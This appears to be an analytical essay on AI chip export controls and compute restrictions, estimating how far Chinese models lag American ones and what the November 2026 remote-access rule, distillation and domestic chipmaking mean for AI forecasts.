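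In the strike model described earlier, factories replace destroyed chips, which suggests a weakness in this answer. Suppose the world's chip stock doubles every year for five years after the deal, and both sides then destroy everything they have added. By then, factories would be making chips fast enough to replace the pre-deal stock in a little over two weeks, so the threat of destruction would have to cover the factories as well.

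The main alternative reverses Plan A's priorities. Governments would severely restrict the chip supply and let algorithms advance as fast as the remaining chips allow. One commenter calls this Plan A* and thinks that in many cases it would gain 15 to 30 years on its own. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that compute limits would be easier to enforce, and lists this version among the plans it proposes that forecasters develop.

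The commenter's estimate of 15 to 30 years probably requires removing chips, not just halting their growth. In the AI Futures Model run described earlier, stopping the growth of compute in 2029 delays superintelligence by only about four years. A tenfold cut just after AI had automated coding would stretch the last step to between 8 and 24 years, which overlaps much more with the commenter's range.

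But a deep cut for licensed developers makes a covert project relatively stronger. If licensed developers have 10 million H100e for research instead of 100 million, a covert project with 500,000 is 20 times smaller instead of 200. The covert project also still gets the published algorithms, which would then provide most of the progress. One author makes this objection, arguing that algorithms spread to covert projects and compute doesn't.

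Another participant would go further and dismantle the chip supply chain, including the factories and the most advanced lithography machines. He expects rebuilding it and training leading models again to take 10 to 20 years, so a collapse of the deal would no longer start an immediate race. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter more if few other chips existed. By 2040, the owners of the hidden chips might have made software 10 or 100 times as efficient and might be only a few years from automating AI research.

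The participant thinks governments willing to destroy their own factories would be too afraid of AI to cheat, and that spies would have a better than 70% chance of discovering any attempt. Another participant objects that fear doesn't remove the temptation, because each country would still gain power from AI slightly better than the agreement allows. Chip failures may also limit how long a cheating project could last. The first participant believes most AI chips fail after about five years of use. If so, a project started in 2030 would have lost most of its chips by 2035, when nobody would be making replacements.

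## Checking the models against Chinese AI since 2022

By December 2026 the United States had restricted China's access to advanced AI chips for a little over four years. During that time the best Chinese models were usually four to nine months behind the best American ones, depending on the measure. Analysts can use these lags to test a scenario that puts China a few months behind, but the lags are much weaker evidence of what the restrictions achieved, because nobody knows how far behind China would have been without the restrictions.

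### How far behind Chinese models have been

Only American models have topped Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months. That average is based on data through December 2025.

Two organisations measured the gap between open-weight and closed AI models in 2026, and they disagree about whether it is growing. Epoch AI compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Between January and May 2026 the open models were four months, or 8 index points, behind on average, up from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months and 7 points. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found the gap narrowing on cyber tasks. In July 2026 it judged that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap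 had been six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reports.

Figures from the autumn point to a somewhat wider gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November, cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It also cites an Epoch AI estimate that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests, without naming a source, that the lag could reach nine months. On the Artificial Analysis index, another average of benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 47. This 18-point gap isn't comparable with older ones because Artificial Analysis recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

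Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of models. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but some are American, and some strong Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. A lag for open models is therefore only a rough guide to China's position. Cyber tasks also test narrower skills than a broad index, and a developer can catch up in one field while falling behind in others.

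The direction of measurement matters more. All these lags are measured back to when the leader reached the follower's current level, while the lead in a scenario model is measured forward to when the follower will reach the leader's current level. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough estimate of the forward lead too. OpenAI released o3, which scored 147.3, in April 2025, and the first Chinese model to beat it was Kimi K2.5, nine months later in January 2026. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and Chinese models passed it eight months later, in April 2026. The four-month gap for open models is also longer when measured forward, since closing a gap of 8 points takes seven months at Moonshot's pace of 13.8 points a year.

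The lag is also hard to measure because scores jump with each release. scaling01 points out that two models rarely have the same score, so the analyst has to choose which American model to count from. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. It came out eight months after GPT-5, which it beat, and five months after Gemini 3 Pro, which it didn't. Either figure is a defensible estimate of the lag, but scaling01 prefers to avoid choosing by fitting a smooth trend to each country's models.

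Some authors measure the gap in percentage points instead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that technological leads in AI don't last. But a percentage gap also shrinks when both countries' models approach the top score on a test. Each American advantage was brief, as Abiri says, but American developers were still several months ahead in 2026 because they had released better models in the meantime.

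### Why a lag doesn't measure the effect of controls

The length of China's lag doesn't show how much of it the controls caused. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind. The controls added six months if the models would otherwise have been one month behind, but only one month if less money and a later start would have left them six months behind anyway.

Comparing the years before and after the controls doesn't help much either. Epoch AI's series begins with GPT-4 in March 2023, five months after the first rule. The controls also kept changing, and not always in the same direction, since the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened them in January 2026. Over the same years, Chinese developers copied more from American models, and both countries spent far more on AI.

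The difference in spending is large enough to explain part of the lag. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, about four and a half times Alibaba's planned yearly average. Chan attributes Chinese developers' shortage of compute to both export controls and limited capital, but doesn't say how much each contributed. McGuire's argument about Nvidia's lost sales suggests that the two causes also overlap.

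The French company Mistral provides a rough comparison, because the controls did not stop it from buying Nvidia's best chips. Its Mistral Medium 3 scored only 134.9 on Epoch AI's index in May 2025, while Alibaba's Qwen3, released about a week earlier, scored 139.4. This shows that unrestricted access to chips is not enough to keep a developer near the frontier. It can't show how much the controls set Alibaba back, because the two companies differ in size, funding and much else.

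A better study would start with a forecast of how much compute each Chinese developer would have acquired without an export control, written before the control took effect. The researchers would need to know how much compute each developer used, including compute on rented chips, which cloud companies don't disclose. They would also need several developers that the same control affected to different degrees. If the companies that lost the most chips slowed down the most, while others with the same trouble distilling American models kept their pace, the loss of chips would be the likely cause.

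Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, made a somewhat similar comparison, but of developers' behaviour instead of their models' capability. They counted how often developers "forked", or copied, public code repositories for language models around major US policy events. Weekly forks per repository rose by 0.143 for repositories associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference was largest around export controls that directly limited access to compute. Other news in the same weeks may have contributed, so this association does not prove that the controls caused the change.

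### The rule of November 2026 as a test

The US rule on overseas data centres, in force since 19 November 2026, is the closest so far to a test of chip denial because it has a clear starting date, it threatens access to chips that Chinese developers already use, and some developers depend on those chips much more than others.

The rule's threshold, equal to about 750 H100s, applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American. A Chinese company can't avoid the limit by having a middleman rent the chips or train a model on its behalf. Switching chips already in a foreign data centre to large-scale work for Chinese customers also requires a licence,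 according to The National Law Review.

Several features of the restrictions could make the loss smaller than it looks. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* describes an exemption for systems that only recommend products or content, which could help companies with large shopping or video platforms. The threshold also seems to let Chinese customers rent small numbers of chips at many unconnected sites, which would be useful for experiments but not for one very large training run.

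Officials will review licence applications case by case, so the effect also depends on how many they approve. Guidance from 1 December gives some existing operators until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, according to VOA. The legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation.

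#### How much compute is at stake

Hindustan Times reports an IFP estimate that rented foreign compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth. If the 1.9 million H100e that China owned at the end of 2025 were the other three-quarters, China would have been renting about 630,000 H100e. That is just below the range of 670,000 to 9 million given earlier, which makes the larger estimates of the rule's effect less likely.

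With the illustrative values used throughout (ζ = 0.6 and β = 0.8), a typical Chinese developer would slow by a factor of 1.25 if it permanently lost a quarter of its compute. Losing the smuggled chips as well would raise the factor to 1.6, but that is an extreme case because smuggled chips already in China keep working and better enforcement stops only new ones. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had introduced technology to track its chips' locations, which should make smuggling harder.

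Chinese AI companies differ widely in their access to chips, which the national average doesn't show. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas Nvidia chips, while other developers combine Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they get priority for the best Chinese ones. Smaller companies such as Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek lack these advantages and must keep releasing models to raise money.

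The slowdown models assume that a developer that loses chips keeps its staff and carries on more slowly. An unprofitable company might instead run out of money or lose its best engineers, a risk that a Shanghai investor raised with Hindustan Times. That company would then slow down far more than the formula predicts, though the slowdown for China as a whole could be smaller if the engineers moved to Alibaba or ByteDance and took their ideas with them.

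#### The reported delays

The most specific forecasts come from a Reuters article carried by The Business Times. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. A person with knowledge of the company said Moonshot expects this six-month interval to grow to 12 months or longer if it loses all its overseas compute. The same person estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to around the middle of 2027, about six months after the January release that the usual schedule would imply.

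If each major release is an equal step in capability, doubling the interval between releases means a slowdown factor of 2. Under the formula, a developer would have to lose about 59% of its compute to slow down that much. A loss of that size is plausible for Moonshot, which rents its training compute and prioritizes overseas providers, so the forecast is compatible with the formula. However, the company hasn't published what share of its compute it rents overseas.

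Zhipu's GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because of safeguards against distillation, and the company had hoped to release it by the end of 2026. One of Reuters' sources said the new chip rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. On this account, the loss of compute would cause only the delay beyond December, which hasn't happened yet.

All these dates are forecasts by people Reuters doesn't name. Moonshot's longer interval also depends on the company losing all its overseas compute, which it is trying to avoid by renting more in Europe and approaching Chinese chipmakers. Blocked distillation affects the forecasts too. A source said Moonshot had begun to distil models from Google and Meta because copying from Anthropic and OpenAI had become harder. If Kimi K4 is late, outsiders won't be able to tell from its release date whether lost compute or blocked distillation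 was responsible.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that its shortage of compute could get worse over the next two years. Named executives are easier to hold to their statements than anonymous sources are, but these statements are also predictions. The first physical evidence is a surplus of computing capacity in Asia, which Bloomberg reported in late November, according to Tom's Hardware. The surplus suggests that Chinese customers are losing access, but it doesn't show that their models are improving more slowly.

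By early December no company had reported a delay clearly due to the rule alone. The rule's effects should be clearer during 2027. If Kimi K4 appears in January with the usual improvement, either Moonshot found other chips or compute matters less than the models assume. If Moonshot falls far behind while companies with more Chinese hardware keep their pace, that would support the models. If all of them slow down equally, blocked distillation would be the more likely explanation.

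### How Chinese developers adapted

Chinese developers have responded to the shortage partly by making their models more efficient, using several methods that Chan describes. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", in which only a small part of the model works on each piece of text. DeepSeek and Moonshot have developed forms of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the others, that need less computation. Moonshot and Alibaba also store the numbers in some of their models with only four bits each, which saves memory and computation but can make a model slightly worse.

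The savings in training computation appear substantial. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about a sixteenth as much computation to train as GPT-5, yet it scored only 3.5 index points lower. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. Neither estimate includes computation used for experiments, and DeepSeek's also excludes the computation American companies used for models whose outputs it may have copied.

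It is less clear that the controls caused this efficiency. Jin and colleagues find that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards subjects such as compressing models and running them with less compute, relative to other countries' research. That supports the earlier idea that a developer short of chips will look for different algorithms. In the slowdown models, a shortage reduces the amount of research but doesn't change its direction. However, many of these methods reduce the compute needed to run a model, not to train it. They help with training only indirectly, by freeing some chips that would otherwise serve customers.

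DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, became the standard example in this debate. It came out four months after OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, and DeepSeek charged about 4% of o1's price. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* cites DeepSeek, along with Huawei's work on chips, as evidence that Chinese companies are hard to slow down. But DeepSeek trained R1 on Nvidia's H800, which American companies could legally sell to China until October 2023. R1 therefore shows what a good team could do under weak export controls, but it is little evidence of how strict controls would affect Chinese progress.

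Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* reports that DeepSeek calls its limited access to chips a significant obstacle. Rhodium also expects developers in other countries to use DeepSeek's published methods to build bigger models rather than to buy fewer chips. More efficient methods therefore narrow the gap permanently only if Chinese developers keep finding them faster than American developers copy them.

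Chinese companies also delayed the effects of the restrictions. Newspapers reported the coming limits on high-bandwidth memory six months before they took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the warning to stockpile it. Companies that couldn't import chips rented them abroad. Renting may continue on a smaller scale, since a consultant told Hindustan Times that middlemen could lease capacity in places such as Japan or Kazakhstan. The November rule applies there too, so this would depend on weak enforcement.

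The slowest adaptation is the move to Chinese chips. In 2025 Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips whenever they could get them, because the software for Chinese chips was unstable and poorly documented. By late 2026 some had little choice but to use Chinese chips. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips of its own design, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

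### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Some critics argue that chip controls help China in the long run, because they force Chinese companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers. Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, told The Straits Times that the latest restrictions could accelerate this shift and that it would become "irreversible" once Chinese hardware and software worked well together. He also expects acute pressure on Chinese developers in the short term.

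The mechanism is plausible because few Chinese developers had a reason to put up with Huawei's software while they could get Nvidia's chips. Once they have to use it, they report its faults and write programs for it, which makes it more attractive to the next customer. Chinese chips rose from under 10% of the Chinese market before 2023 to 41% in 2025, according to figures Chan cites. The bank UBS thinks Chinese chipmakers could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028.

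Market share is a poor measure of success here because it rises when foreign supply disappears. Suppose China gets 40 units of new compute from its own factories and 60 from abroad. If controls cut the foreign supply to under five units, the domestic share rises from 40% to about 90%, even though domestic production hasn't changed and China gets less than half as much new compute as before.

Extra demand alone also can't overcome a shortage of memory or machines. The chipmaker CXMT has started to produce HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, though Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. But the share of working chips on SMIC's production line for Huawei's AI processors rose from 20% to 40% in about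 a year, according to press reports from early 2025 that Rhodium Group cites. That alone would double the output from the same number of wafers.

The argument that controls backfire, like the case for controls, has to be judged against what China would have done without them. In 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, China planned to lead every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. Chan believes that American restrictions, beginning in the first Trump administration, made this long-standing policy urgent. Nobody has shown how much sooner China will have a given chip as a result. According to Rhodium Group, many American policymakers had accepted by early 2025 that the controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance, and hoped that China would struggle without foreign help.

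Both sides can be right about different periods. Suppose controls cut China's yearly supply of new compute to a fifth of what it would have been, roughly what McGuire's figures imply for 2026. If they also raise the yearly growth factor of that supply by 20%, supply returns to its old path after about nine years, or about four if they raise it by 50%. China's total stock of chips would take longer to recover, because it would still lack the chips China didn't get in the earlier years. Forecasters who expect superintelligence in the late 2030s therefore need to account for the backfire argument, while those who expect it in 2028 can mostly ignore it.

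Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term, may speed up Chinese chipmaking later, and are unlikely to stop Chinese progress in the long run. He told VOA that the performance gap should widen for now, and that the real test would be models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

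#### The Soviet precedent

The Cold War provides a longer but disputed precedent. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their limits on exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. The limits covered advanced computers, and Soviet computing stayed years behind. Supporters of export controls attribute this lag partly to the limits. Sceptics point to central planning and to the Soviet Union's decision in the late 1960s to copy IBM's System/360 computers instead of developing its own designs further.

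That decision was an early case of drafting. Copying gave Soviet engineers a proven design and access to a large body of software, but it also committed them to machines that IBM had announced years before. As with China, no one can observe how the Soviet Union would have done with free access to Western computers. The comparison is also weak because China, unlike the Soviet Union, has competing private companies and a huge electronics industry that sells to the whole world.

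### What the scenarios predicted for China

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, so part of its account of 2026 can now be checked. The table compares its main assumptions about China with what has happened.

| Assumption in *AI 2027* | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China has about 12 to 14% of the world's AI compute, including chips abroad | About 8% owned, including smuggled chips, or about 11% with IFP's share for rented chips |
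| China is three to six months behind | Mostly three to seven months measured backward, and eight to nine months measured forward |
| China begins to pool its chips in a national project in 2026 | No public sign of pooling on that scale |
| Chinese developers keep using large amounts of foreign compute | True until November 2026, and in doubt since |

The scenario's forecast of China's compute was fairly good, if a little high. Its forecast of the lag was also about right when measured backward, but too short when measured as a forward lead. Its clearest miss so far is pooling, although a secret project could exist and the scenario doesn't complete the pooling until 2027.

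In *AI 2027*, China stays close to the American leader by pooling its chips. In the earlier calculation, a Chinese developer with only 1% of the world's compute would be 13 to 14 months behind. Chinese developers stayed within eight or nine months without pooling, so something else closed about five months of the gap. Drafting is the obvious candidate, since ChinaTalk estimates that it saves China about six months. But ChinaTalk got that estimate by comparing a calculated lag with the observed one, so it isn't independent confirmation. Better Chinese algorithms could also account for the five months. *AI 2027* came close to the right lag for what seems to be the wrong reason, so its success so far is little evidence that its compute model works.

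In early 2025, American officials expected the effect of the controls to become clearer as Nvidia's Blackwell chips spread through data centres outside China, according to Rhodium Group. Rhodium thought Blackwell would be the dominant platform there by 2026. By the middle of 2026, the gap had narrowed on the UK institute's measure and grown by only a month on Epoch AI's. The officials were wrong about the timing, but that doesn't refute their reasoning, because Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips abroad. Moonshot reportedly had a $150 million deal for access to Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and gave it up only after the November rule.

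The easiest forecast to check in the coming months comes from outside the scenario literature. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027. According to Hindustan Times, Zhipu's head, Tang Jie, replied that it "won't take that long". Chinese developers took eight or nine months to match o3 and GPT-5. If they took as long to match Fable, counting from June, they would do so in February or March 2027, shortly after the deadline for data centres to obtain their licences.
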